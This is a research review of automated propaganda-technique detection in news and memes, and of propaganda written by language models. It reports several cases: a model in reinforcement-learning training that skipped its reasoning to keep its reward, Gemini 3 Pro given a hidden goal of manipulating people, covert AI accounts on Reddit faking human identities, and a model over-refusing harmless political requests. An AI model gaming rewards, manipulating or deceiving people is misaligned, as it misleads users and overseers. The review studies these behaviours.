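Labelling the techniques in thousands of articles or memes requires software. For news text, researchers have mostly used fine-tuned classifiers, which are models that first learn general patterns of language from a large amount of text and are then trained further on examples that people have labelled. In the 2020 SemEval competition, a team called ApplicaAI fine-tuned a language model named RoBERTa, used this first system to label extra text, trained another system on the result and combined the two. The team came first at naming techniques.

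Jose and Greenstadt compared ApplicaAI's scores with those of three general-purpose language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on six techniques in news articles. They tried several kinds of instructions, and the table shows GPT-4's F1 scores with one of the two that worked best for it, which told it to write down relevant knowledge before answering. The table also includes the system Da San Martino and colleagues built in 2019.

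| Technique | ApplicaAI (2020) | GPT-4 | 2019 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-waving | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Name calling | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Doubt | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average (macro-F1) | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The language models were probably closer to ApplicaAI than the table suggests. The 2020 competition had separate tasks for finding passages that contain a technique and for naming the technique in passages the organisers had already marked. ApplicaAI's scores appear to come from the naming task, whereas the language models had to do both. The 2019 system also had to do both, and its average is slightly lower than GPT-4's.

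The language models also marked far too many passages. With one example in its instructions, GPT-3.5 found 52% of the exaggerations and minimisations, but only 6% of the passages it marked were correct. Jose and Greenstadt ask whether some of the apparent errors are techniques that the annotators missed. Some probably are, since the annotators of this corpus often overlooked passages. But at these rates, for every 100 passages the annotators marked, GPT-3.5 would mark about 800 that they had not. For even half of those 800 to be real, the annotators would have to have missed four exaggerations or minimisations for each one they marked.

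Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on each technique did not help overall, as its average score was 0.11 with fine-tuning and 0.12 without it. All three language models date from early 2024 and have since been replaced by much more capable ones, so these scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

### From a meme to a list of labels

A classifier for memes usually has two encoders. The text encoder splits the caption into short pieces and converts them into a list of numbers. Its training gives similar numbers to texts that people use in similar ways. The image encoder converts pixels into another list. A final layer turns both lists into a score for each technique, and the system assigns the techniques whose scores pass a cut-off. Fine-tuning adjusts the system to match the annotators' labels as closely as possible.

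Researchers can combine, or fuse, the text and the image at different points:

- In late fusion, each encoder has its own final layer, and the system averages the two sets of scores.
- In middle fusion, the system joins the two lists of numbers and passes them to a small network, which produces one set of scores.
- In early fusion, the words and the parts of the picture go through one network together, so the network can relate a word to an object in the picture.

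Mohiuddin, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *MemeGuard*, used a form of late fusion on 3,745 Bengali memes, which they had labelled only as propaganda or not. Leaving out a scaling factor, their system computes

final score = a × text score + (1 − a) × image score

and learns the weight *a* from the training memes. The best text model had a macro-F1 of 0.803 and the best image model 0.789, while the fused system reached 0.854.

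This is an additive system of the kind that Hessel and Lee described, so it can't separate ironic memes from sincere ones in general. Adding the image still improved its score by five points. The caption and the picture can each supply a separate clue, such as an insult and a party flag, without the system relating one to the other. A better score with the image is therefore weak evidence that a system understands the combination. (The image encoder does receive the caption too, as pixels, so it may pick up a little of the combination by itself.)

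A researcher can instead prompt a vision-language model by writing instructions that list the techniques, attaching the meme and asking for an answer in words. This requires no training on labelled memes, so adding a technique or switching to another language is easy. But unless the instructions include examples, the model cannot learn how freely a particular group of annotators uses each label. The researcher also has no cut-off to raise if the model assigns a label too often.

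### The first meme classifiers

In 2021, Dimitrov and colleagues tried all three kinds of fusion on their 950 memes, training on 687 and testing on 200. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Input | System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always answers "Smears" | 29.0 | 3.1 |
| Image | ResNet-152 | 29.9 | 8.0 |
| Text | BERT | 37.7 | 15.6 |
| Both | BERT and ResNet-152, late fusion | 30.7 | 1.1 |
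| Both | BERT and ResNet-152, middle fusion | 38.1 | 10.6 |
| Both | MMBT, early fusion | 44.2 | 8.3 |
| Both | VisualBERT, a joint model | 48.3 | 11.9 |

The image encoder alone barely beat a program that always gives the same answer, and averaging its scores with BERT's did worse than BERT alone. VisualBERT did best on micro-F1. It had an advantage because it had trained earlier on pictures and captions together, whereas the encoders in the fused systems had learned from text and images separately.

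BERT had the best macro-F1 although it used only the text. VisualBERT must therefore have gained mainly on the common labels and lost on rarer ones.

### A winner that ignored the picture

By the 2024 competition, the English collection had grown to 10,000 memes. Teams had to find the techniques in the whole meme, and most used both the text and the picture. The winning team, HierarchyEverywhere, gave its model only the text. Its hierarchical F1, which gives partial credit for answers in the right group, was 0.746. The runner-up scored 0.707, and the baseline that always answers "Smears" scored 0.447.

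Dimitrov and colleagues report that the winning team also trained on additional datasets and used a model designed for hierarchies of labels. These choices may explain its win, and adding the image might have improved its results. Still, a system can lead this competition without using the image.

The annotators' method helps to explain this. They had already found 16,629 of the 23,052 labels (72%) in the text. A system that found all of these and added none from the image would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.72 and an ordinary micro-F1 of 0.84. Hierarchical F1 is a different measure, but the calculation suggests that teams still had more to gain from analysing the text better than from using the image. A system can also guess some of the labels that the image adds without using it. More than half of the memes contain smears, so "Smears" is a likely label when a caption mentions a politician,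 whatever the photograph shows.

The teams then had to label memes in three languages for which they had no training data:

| Language | Labels already in the text | "Smears" baseline | English winner | Best system | Systems above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72% | 0.447 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 12 of 13 |
| Bulgarian | 59% | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.627 | 4 of 7 |
| Macedonian | 52% | 0.555 | 0.357 | 0.637 | 3 of 7 |
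| Arabic | – | 0.486 | 0.437 | 0.526 | 2 of 7 |

(The Arabic text task used fewer memes than the whole-meme task, so the first percentage would not be comparable.)

The system that won in English scored below the baseline in all three. The missing image may have contributed, since the text contains fewer of the labels in Bulgarian and Macedonian, and so may the team's use of machine translation into English. Smears are also much more common in those two collections, which helps the baseline and hurts a system that learned from English memes. The results don't separate these causes.

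Systems that used the image could fail in a new language too. In the simpler task of deciding whether a meme uses any technique, the team LMEME combined text and image features and came joint first in English, with a macro-F1 of 0.810. It also came first in Bulgarian, but in Arabic it came last of the 14 teams, with 0.362.

### Putting the picture into words

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2024) had the best whole-meme system in all three of the new languages. In *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, they asked GPT-4 to describe each meme and gave the description to RoBERTa along with the meme's own text. The organisers say the winning system also had an image encoder, but the team explains that it ran out of time to use that version for the final test.

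They used the English development memes to compare the two ways of adding the picture. Their image encoder was CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions.

| Input to the classifier | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.667 |
| Text and CLIP's image features | 0.652 |
| Text and GPT-4's description | 0.699 |
| Text, description and image features | 0.711 |

The description helped, but the image features alone did not. Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that image encoders capture what is visible but not what it stands for. An encoder may detect a hammer and sickle without connecting it to an accusation of communism, while a written description can include that connection.

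But GPT-4 did more than describe the pictures. The team told it that memes are a popular tool in disinformation campaigns and asked it what the person who posted the meme was trying to convey. When its answer was unsatisfactory, the team used other instructions that named three techniques, including smears. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4's interpretation of the words, or from its knowledge of American politics. Descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from the caption alone would be a good control.

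Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, found a similar pattern on the English test memes of the same competition. A text classifier scored 0.558 when given only the meme's words and 0.571 when also given an automatic caption of the picture. When they tidied the captions and added explanations written by GPT-4o, the classifier averaged 0.602 over five sets of explanations. CLIP, fine-tuned on the text and image together, scored 0.582.

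GPT-4o scored 0.542 when it chose the labels itself, but a classifier given only GPT-4o's explanations averaged 0.561. The explanations may have described many of the memes reasonably well. GPT-4o may have scored lower because it wasn't trained on how these annotators used the 22 labels, which the classifier could learn from 7,000 training examples. If so, a low score from a model without that training doesn't necessarily mean that its explanations of the memes were wrong.

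Comparisons between studies can easily hide the effect of the image. The text-only classifier of Meguellati and colleagues scored 0.558, while the text-only winner of the competition scored 0.746 on the same task. This gap is several times as large as any improvement either group got by adding the image. Meguellati and colleagues deliberately used simple, untuned models, so their results are useful for comparing those models with each other, but not with systems from other studies.

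### Prompting models with Ukrainian memes

Andrushko and colleagues tested four vision-language models, by prompting alone, on their 200 Ukrainian wartime memes and on 158 memes from the 2021 test set, whose text they had translated into Ukrainian. Each model received the transcribed text, the image, or both. The table gives hierarchical micro-F1 for the models and for a baseline that assigns labels at random according to how common they are.

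| Model | Translated: text | Translated: image | Translated: both | Native: text | Native: image | Native: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.556 | 0.592 | 0.613 | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.288 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.416 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.326 | 0.337 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.440 | 0.483 | 0.537 | 0.305 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
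| Random baseline | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

"Image" here means the complete meme, including the words written on it. A model that reads well can get everything from the image, and "both" only adds a typed copy of the words. The picture's contribution is therefore the difference between "text" and "both". This difference is positive for every model on both sets of memes (eight comparisons). It ranges from 0.06 to 0.11 on the translated memes and from 0.02 to 0.05 on the native ones, though the exact sizes are uncertain because there are so few memes.

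All four models did much worse on the native memes. GPT-4.1-mini scored about the same on the English originals of the translated memes, with 0.603 for both inputs, so translation doesn't explain the drop. Part of the drop comes from the mix of labels, which also lowers the random baseline, but GPT-4.1-mini's lead over that baseline shrank too, from 0.24 to 0.13. Andrushko and colleagues suggest that the models did worse because many native memes use no technique and the others require local knowledge. The 2021 memes have also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

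Adding the image to the text sometimes made the models assign too many labels. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's recall on the native memes from 0.310 to 0.442 but lowered its precision from 0.343 to 0.279. When Andrushko and colleagues scored each meme separately and averaged the results, this model scored 0.388 with the text alone and 0.276 with the image added. They think the models treated wartime imagery as extra evidence of persuasion. On the same measure, the image instead raised GPT-4.1-mini's average from 0.235 to 0.270.

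People did considerably better. The two annotators' labels for the native memes matched with an F1 of 0.643, on a measure similar but not identical to the one used for the systems.

Performance also varied by technique. Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the two smallest models, defaulted to the loaded language label when other labels were correct. It never correctly identified transfer, glittering generalities, causal oversimplification or the black-and-white fallacy in either collection. Transfer is one of the two labels that annotators may use only for images, so missing every case suggests that the model makes poor use of the picture.

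The instructions also affected the results. Only two of the translated memes have no technique, but when given only the text, both Qwen models answered "No Propaganda" for 31 of the translated memes. When the researchers removed that option, Qwen3-VL-4B named a technique for most of the 31, while Qwen3-VL-8B usually gave no label. All four models are small or have since been overtaken, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

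### Training with rewards

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision*, trained a vision-language model instead of only prompting it. They started with a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They first trained it on labelled memes, with explanations and examples of step-by-step reasoning written by other AI models. They then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers for each meme, and a formula scored each answer, mainly on whether it had the correct label and the required format. Training then made the answers that scored above average more likely.

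The researchers also had to reward longer reasoning. Without this, the model learned to shorten or skip its reasoning because it was still rewarded for the rest of the answer.

On the Hateful Memes collection of Kiela and colleagues, the trained model classified 82.0% of memes correctly, compared with 79.9% for the best earlier system the researchers list. Models given only the text or only the image got at most 64%, and always answering "not hateful" would get 62.5%. Since neither the text nor the image helps much alone, the trained model almost certainly used both. But it was also much larger than the text-only and image-only models, so its size may explain part of the difference.

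The other test, *ArMeme* (Alam, Hasnat and colleagues, 2024), sorted 5,725 Arabic images into propaganda, not propaganda, other, and not a meme, but did not label techniques. The trained model reached a macro-F1 of 0.612, compared with at most 0.509 for text-only models and 0.402 for image-only models. The "not a meme" category includes images such as a photograph of book covers, which are clearly easier to classify with the picture. Because that category counts for a quarter of the macro-F1, the gain is weaker evidence than it seems that images help detect propaganda.

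Kmainasi and colleagues could have measured the picture's contribution more directly by giving the same trained model only the text. They compared it with a similar model trained only to classify, without explanations or rewards. The classification-only model classified more images correctly (76.6% against 72.8%) but had a slightly lower macro-F1 of 0.594. Even the model with the best macro-F1 found only 41.8% of the propaganda memes.

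Training mattered a lot for the Arabic images. The researchers prompted nine models without further training, including GPT-4.1, and none had a macro-F1 above 0.39. The categories are hard for people too, as the annotators' agreement (alpha) of 0.53 shows.

The training did use technique labels. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each labelled the Arabic memes for 23 techniques, and Gemini 3 Pro merged their answers. Adding these labels to the first stage of training raised macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.51. After reinforcement learning, the scores of versions with and without the labels differed by only about 0.02. The labels seem to have helped the model early on but mattered less once it was trained with rewards.

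### Testing for use of both parts

Researchers can test whether a system uses the picture by swapping pictures between memes. If its labels stay the same, the system is ignoring the picture. If they change, it is using the picture, though not necessarily correctly. To check that, researchers also need pairs for which people have agreed on the right answer, like the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes collection.

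Researchers have to choose these pairs carefully. With the memes about the mayor, a system that simply treats floods as bad news would correctly answer "Smears" for the praise over the flooded street and drop the label when the praise appears over the repaired bridge. The neutral caption over the flood would reveal the flaw, because the system would wrongly answer "Smears" there too. To detect an additive system as well, the test needs sincere and ironic versions of both praise and blame.

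With a larger collection, researchers can use Hessel and Lee's method to measure how much a system depends on the combination:

1. Run the system on every caption with every picture, which means 40,000 pairs for 200 memes.
2. Average the scores for each caption over all the pictures, and for each picture over all the captions.
3. For each real meme, add its caption's average to its picture's average and subtract the average of all the scores.

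The resulting scores are the closest a purely additive system can get to the original scores. If both sets give the same F1, the original system gained nothing from relating the caption to the picture.

In both tests, a meme's caption is a practical problem because it is part of the image and moves with the photograph. Andrushko and colleagues had to solve this to translate the 2021 memes. Their software found and erased the words in each image, filled in the background and wrote the Ukrainian text on top. After checking the results by hand, they kept 158 of 200 memes. Most of the rejected memes had badly placed new text, and fewer had lost important parts of the picture. Removing the words without replacing them should therefore work for most memes.

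Researchers could then compare four inputs:

| Input | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Transcribed text | Techniques that the model finds in the words |
| Picture with the words erased | Techniques that it finds in the picture |
| Erased picture and transcribed text | Techniques that it finds with both parts |
| Original meme | The same, but the model must also read the words, and it can use their layout and lettering |

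The second input was missing from the Ukrainian study, so its scores can't show how much the models got from the pictures alone.

Researchers could also score systems only on labels that depend on the image. The 2024 collection already allows an approximate version of this test. Its annotators gave 2,321 memes the label Smears only after seeing the picture, and never gave it to 4,841 others. A system that uses the picture well should assign Smears much more often in the first group. Both groups are needed because a system that always assigns Smears would find all 2,321 but also mislabel the other 4,841.

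A text-only system may still do somewhat better than chance on this test, because captions in the first group may mention politicians more often. Also, a label that annotators added after seeing the picture may depend only on the picture, as when a photograph is insulting under any caption. Annotators could label the pictures alone if the words were erased, which wasn't practical in 2021. The labels that apply to the whole meme but to neither part by itself would then be a much stricter test, and a system that ignores the picture, like the 2024 winner, could only guess at them from the caption.

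## Which techniques do language models use when they write propaganda?

The most detailed evidence on the techniques in AI-made propaganda comes from news-style articles, not memes. For *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt had three language models write propaganda and compared it with human-written propaganda. They started with 1,000 news articles, 553 propaganda and 447 not, and had a language model reduce each one to a thesis, a short statement of its main point. Some theses were quite dull, such as the claim that Bahrain was ready to welcome more workers from the Philippines.

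GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 then wrote articles from these theses. The models received one set of instructions to write propaganda that took an extreme position in an urgent tone, and another to write neutral news.

To count the techniques, the researchers trained six classifiers on the 2019 news corpus, one for each of its most common techniques except repetition. Each classifier labels a single sentence as containing the technique or not, so it can't detect a phrase repeated across sentences. On human-written text, the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.82. An earlier version that had to find the exact phrase scored 0.30. A separate classifier, with an F1 of 0.98, classified whole articles as propaganda or not.

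### Checking the detectors on machine-written text

A detector that works on human-written articles may not work on model-written ones. To check this, three experts, two of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled 200 articles by Llama 3.1 without seeing the detectors' labels. The experts agreed well on which articles were propaganda (alpha 0.83), and the propaganda classifier's labels closely matched each expert's (kappa of at least 0.86).

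Agreement on techniques was lower. The table gives a version of kappa that compares how often a technique appears in each article and gives less weight to small differences in the count than to large ones.

| Technique | Between experts | Between detector and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Name calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
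| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

The researchers dropped doubt from the analysis because its detector mainly flagged questions and the experts didn't agree well about doubt either. The other five techniques make up 68% of the labels in the 2019 corpus. The detectors miss some of these instances, so they catch less than the 68% that the paper says they "can reliably catch".

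The experts read nothing by GPT-4o or Mistral Small 3, so the check doesn't show how well the detectors work on those models' writing. It also treated all counts of four or more as the same, so a detector could report 15 uses of loaded language where an expert saw five, and the two would still count as agreeing perfectly. This matters because Llama 3.1's propaganda in a later test averaged 24.1 uses of the techniques per article, or nearly five for each of the five techniques.

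### More flag-waving, fewer insults

The propaganda classifier recognised 99% of the propaganda by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, and 77% of Llama 3.1's. Compared with human propaganda, the three models used the techniques this often:

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as often | More | More |
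| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as often | No clear difference | About twice as often |
| Name calling | About as often | About a third as often | About half as often |

The models share no pattern beyond the first three rows of the table. Llama 3.1's propaganda contains fewer insults, which are the second most common technique in the 2019 corpus, than propaganda written by people. Appeals to fear are more common in GPT-4o's articles than in human work, but not in Llama 3.1's.

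Some of the differences may come from the detectors. The flag-waving detector reacts to phrases such as "our state" even in harmless sentences, like one asking people to pray for the state after an earthquake. If a model often writes "our democracy" and "our community", the detector will count more flag-waving than an expert would. The name-calling detector similarly reacts to insults that an article only quotes. Differences in article length would also affect the counts, which are per article. Judging by the test statistics, this comparison probably covered only about 100 articles per group.

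The human propagandists' articles came from their outlets' ordinary output, written under different instructions or none. The models were prompted to be extreme and urgent, so their greater use of loaded language and exaggeration is unsurprising. A fairer comparison would give human writers the same instructions.

### How much comes from the instructions?

When instructed to write neutral news, all three models used less loaded language, name calling and exaggeration than human journalists did in non-propaganda articles. Llama 3.1's neutral articles averaged between two and three techniques, about a tenth as many as its propaganda articles. So the models don't write in a heated style by default, and changing the instructions made a much bigger difference than changing the model.

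All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. People in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative cues in one version of the experiment, while in the other they didn't mention the cues and instructed it not to deceive. A second language model checked the replies for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and pressure to conform.

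At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the replies when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8% when they didn't. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning other groups were the most common cues under both versions of the instructions. This suggests that the instructions mostly affected how often the model used manipulative cues, while the most common types stayed much the same. But the two versions also differed in their instruction not to deceive, so the gap doesn't come only from naming the cues.

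In the policy discussions, Akbulut and colleagues found that the additional cues had no significant effect on how many people changed their views or acted on them, although both versions worked better than a set of written cards. A text that uses more manipulative techniques is therefore not necessarily more persuasive.

An operator can also order a technique by name. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 attack 972 press releases from American defence, intelligence and research agencies. Each model used each of the 23 techniques on the 2023 news list, once in a press statement and once in a social media post:

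972 press releases × 23 techniques × 3 models × 2 formats = 134,136 texts

The machine-written collection has as many straw men as cases of loaded language because the researchers asked for equal numbers of each, so these counts don't show which techniques language models tend to use. In the 2019 corpus of human-written news, loaded language is about 170 times as common as straw men. The models did differ in their vocabulary. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 used words about care and protection most, followed by words about authority, while Llama 3.1 relied more on words about loyalty.

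Prompting a language model to write texts that use rare techniques could be a cheap way to get training examples. But the model may write something other than what it was asked for, as the human writers for *CoCoLoFa* sometimes seem to have done. People would need to check at least a sample of the texts before using the requested technique as the correct label.

### Refusals and retraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote propaganda on request, but OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the same request. When Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt gave GPT-4o a standing instruction to be factual and not to produce propaganda, the classifier still labelled 99% of its articles as propaganda.

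In the summer of 2026, models still differed widely in how often they agreed to write propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. It counted a response as compliant if it kept the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. Compliance ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Mistral's Ministral 14B. Haiku's low figure partly reflects general caution about politics, since it fully complied with only 70% of requests to post harmless political facts.

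Quelle and colleagues didn't label techniques, but their results show that models can change a message as well as accept or refuse it. The three Ministral models made the claim more harmful in 62% to 67% of their responses, for example by adding an invented detail about turning pathogens into weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but never made a claim more harmful, and toned it down in 35% of cases. Two operators who give the same claim and instructions to different models could therefore get posts that deserve different labels.

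Retraining can make a model much less likely to write propaganda. *When Agents Persuade* retrained Llama 3.1 in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour a neutral article over a propagandistic one on the same thesis. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combined imitation and preference training in a single step. Each version then received the original request for propaganda on 250 new theses.

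| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles the classifier called propaganda | Average techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two experts read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing the classifier's answers. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged that none were. In the middle rows, the version with supervised fine-tuning used slightly more techniques than the DPO version, but the classifier labelled only half as many of its articles as propaganda, so a count of techniques can't replace a judgement about the whole article.

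This kind of training protects the public only if propagandists use the retrained model, but anyone can download the original Llama 3.1 or a version altered to remove its refusals.

### A campaign that published its own instructions

A pro-Russian influence operation known as Storm-1516 seems to have used language models to write propaganda. It spreads stories through CopyCop, a network of websites that look like news outlets, some of which impersonate real French newspapers. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles published on 84 of these sites between December 2024 and December 2025. Insikt Group, a team of security researchers, had already concluded that the articles were probably written by Llama 3.1 and two Llama 3 models altered so that they don't refuse requests.

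Icard and colleagues tested this by having seven models rewrite the articles, on the theory that a model changes AI-written text less than human text. All three suspected models changed the campaign's articles less than they changed articles from real newspapers. So did a Mistral model and another based on Mistral, so the campaign could have used either family. The older models that Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt studied are still relevant, since a real campaign was probably using similar ones in 2025.

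The operators evidently published some of the output without reading it. Icard and colleagues found leftovers from the conversation with the model in 238 articles (9%), spread across 50 of the 84 sites. These included stray English, a claim to be an expert with 30 years' experience, and a remark that the original article did not mention the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The numbers are approximate because the researchers used a language model to find the leftovers and didn't check its results against human labels.

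One article opened with the model's checklist of how it had followed ten instructions. The model was told to rewrite an existing article in French, leave out mentions of other media, condemn Macron, Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, and speak well of Vladimir Putin.

The ten instructions are rare direct evidence of intent. They show the targets and whether the model was supposed to praise or attack them, which a technique label wouldn't show. But none of them specifies a technique, so any name calling an annotator finds in the article may just be how the model carried out an instruction to condemn someone.

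The checklist is limited evidence because it comes from a single article and is the model's account of its instructions, so it may not match their wording. Similar remarks in other articles suggest that the operators used the same instructions more widely, though not necessarily every time.

Icard and colleagues compared the campaign's articles with 2,385 human-written ones on similar topics from the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France:

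| Measure | Campaign | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with a quotation | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The campaign's articles were also vaguer and more negative, and by one measure they became more negative towards the end. One article, for example, accused Macron's government of worsening an economic crisis by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

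Most of these measures are not technique labels. To calculate objectivity, the software counts markers that it treats as factual, mainly names, dates and numbers, and markers of opinion, such as "I" and "our":

objectivity = factual markers / (factual markers + opinion markers)

An invented name or date raises this score as much as a real one does, so the score measures style, not accuracy. The low quotation score has no equivalent on the technique lists either. Leaving out sources resembles card stacking, which is missing from the 2019 list. Software could measure the omission in this study because it could compare the texts with newspaper articles on the same topics. Icard and colleagues link the bicycle story to exaggeration and appeal to fear, but they did not count those techniques across the collection.

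The instructions explain some of the differences. A model told not to mention other media will probably quote less, and one told to condemn several politicians will sound more negative. We can't tell how much the use of AI contributed, because the two collections differ in purpose and outlets as well as authorship. Other propaganda is also weakly sourced. In an earlier set of 100 articles from propaganda sites, which Icard and colleagues cite, annotators found adequate sources in 35%, compared with 80% of mainstream articles. Human-written propaganda on the same topics would be the most useful addition to the comparison.

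The article with the checklist also uses a tactic that isn't on the lists. It repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the financier Jeffrey Epstein alongside a firm rejection of such theories. An annotator might label individual phrases as doubt or deliberate vagueness, but neither label would show that the rejection serves as an excuse to spread the claim.

### Invented people on a debating forum

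Language models can also pose as people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The moderators objected when they found out, and later released the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them.

The accounts claimed an identity, such as member of a profession or survivor of trauma, in 42.9% of the comments. These claims were all false because no such person existed. The accounts cited outside sources in 74.8% of comments and appealed to experience in 64.7%. They disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93.3% and conceded something in 72.6%, so most comments must have done both.

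Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies, which found that most human comments on the forum made no claim to authority. But they didn't code human comments from the same discussions, so some of the difference may come from the topics or the coding. Another language model coded the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors.

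For each post, the system generated 16 possible comments, and a language model chose the one to publish. The models had instructions to disregard ethics, and the released data don't show which of several models wrote each comment. The tactics therefore reflect the whole system, including its instructions and selection step, and we can't infer from them what any one model would do by itself.

Invented identities are difficult to label from the text alone. Suppose a comment begins, "As a nurse, I've seen what this policy does to patients." An annotator might choose appeal to authority, or plain folks if the list still had it, and would give the same label whether a nurse or a language model wrote it. The machine's version is deceptive because the nurse doesn't exist, and only information about the account can reveal that.

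### Repetition across articles and accounts

AI also makes it easier to publish the same message many times. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a Russia-linked propaganda site, reports that the site produced more disinformation after it adopted AI tools. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones.

In the CopyCop collection, nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, also found some repetition on a social network for AI agents. A language model classed 1% of the 673,127 posts as political propaganda, but these made up 42% of all political posts. Of the 347 agents that repeatedly posted such propaganda in a single community, 71 kept telling much the same story.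 People set up and instruct these agents, and some of the posts may be by people posing as agents, so the figures don't show what AI systems would write without human direction.

Annotators look for repetition within one article or meme, so they would miss a claim that appears once in each of 40 articles. Near-copies also distort the statistics. If a campaign puts one article on 20 websites, an appeal to fear in that article counts 20 times. And if some copies end up in a classifier's training data and others in its test data, the classifier can score well by recognising sentences it was trained on. Researchers who count techniques in AI-written propaganda should group the near-copies first and report the size of each group separately.

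## What do AI-generated propaganda memes look like?

The best-known AI-generated propaganda of 2026 is a series of English-language videos in the style of the Lego films. A group in Tehran called Explosive Media began releasing them a week after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The videos combine words and pictures in much the same way as the still-image memes that Dimitrov and colleagues labelled.

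### Toy figures in a real war

One of the videos, "Khamenei again", lasts two minutes and 40 seconds. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes a Lego Donald Trump playing dice in a casino, then standing on a warship above a graveyard of sunken American ships. A rapper tells him, "You crossed the ocean just to find your grave", and the word "L-O-S-E-R" keeps appearing on screen. The lyric could apply to any invader, but the picture shows that it is aimed at Trump.

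*AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, an Associated Press report (McNeil, 2026), describes another video. In it, an Iranian commander raps about destroying bases while Trump falls into a target made of "Epstein files", the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Here the lyrics are about the war, and only the picture refers to the scandal. Other pro-Iran memes refer to a bruise on Trump's hand and to his defence secretary's confirmation hearing, so viewers need to follow American politics closely to understand them.

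Explosive Media's videos are clearly AI-generated, but it is less clear whom the group works for. RRM Canada's government report *Explosive Media* concludes that the group is probably linked to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's supreme leader on the national security council. A man who probably hosted more than 20 of the group's earlier videos worked on Jalili's social media team in 2024. In 2025 he appeared on Jalili's Telegram account, inviting people to follow him at Explosive Media. This is good evidence of a personal connection, but it doesn't show who pays for the videos or approves them.

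The group's representative first denied working for the Iranian government, then told the BBC that the government was a "customer". In a later interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, a member again called the group independent, according to Gooya News' Persian-language report *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026). He said that the group earned money from its music and claimed that a member of the American military donated part of their monthly pay. These statements may not conflict, because an independent group can still make propaganda for a paying customer.

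RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million people saw the videos in March 2026. It puts the likely total at 200 million, partly because platforms often removed the videos. But the report calls the 83 million "users" in some places and "views" in others. If they are views, someone who watched five videos counts five times. Only about 4% came from accounts located in Russia or Iran. News coverage also publicised the videos. McNeil notes that nobody knows how much the videos influenced opinion.

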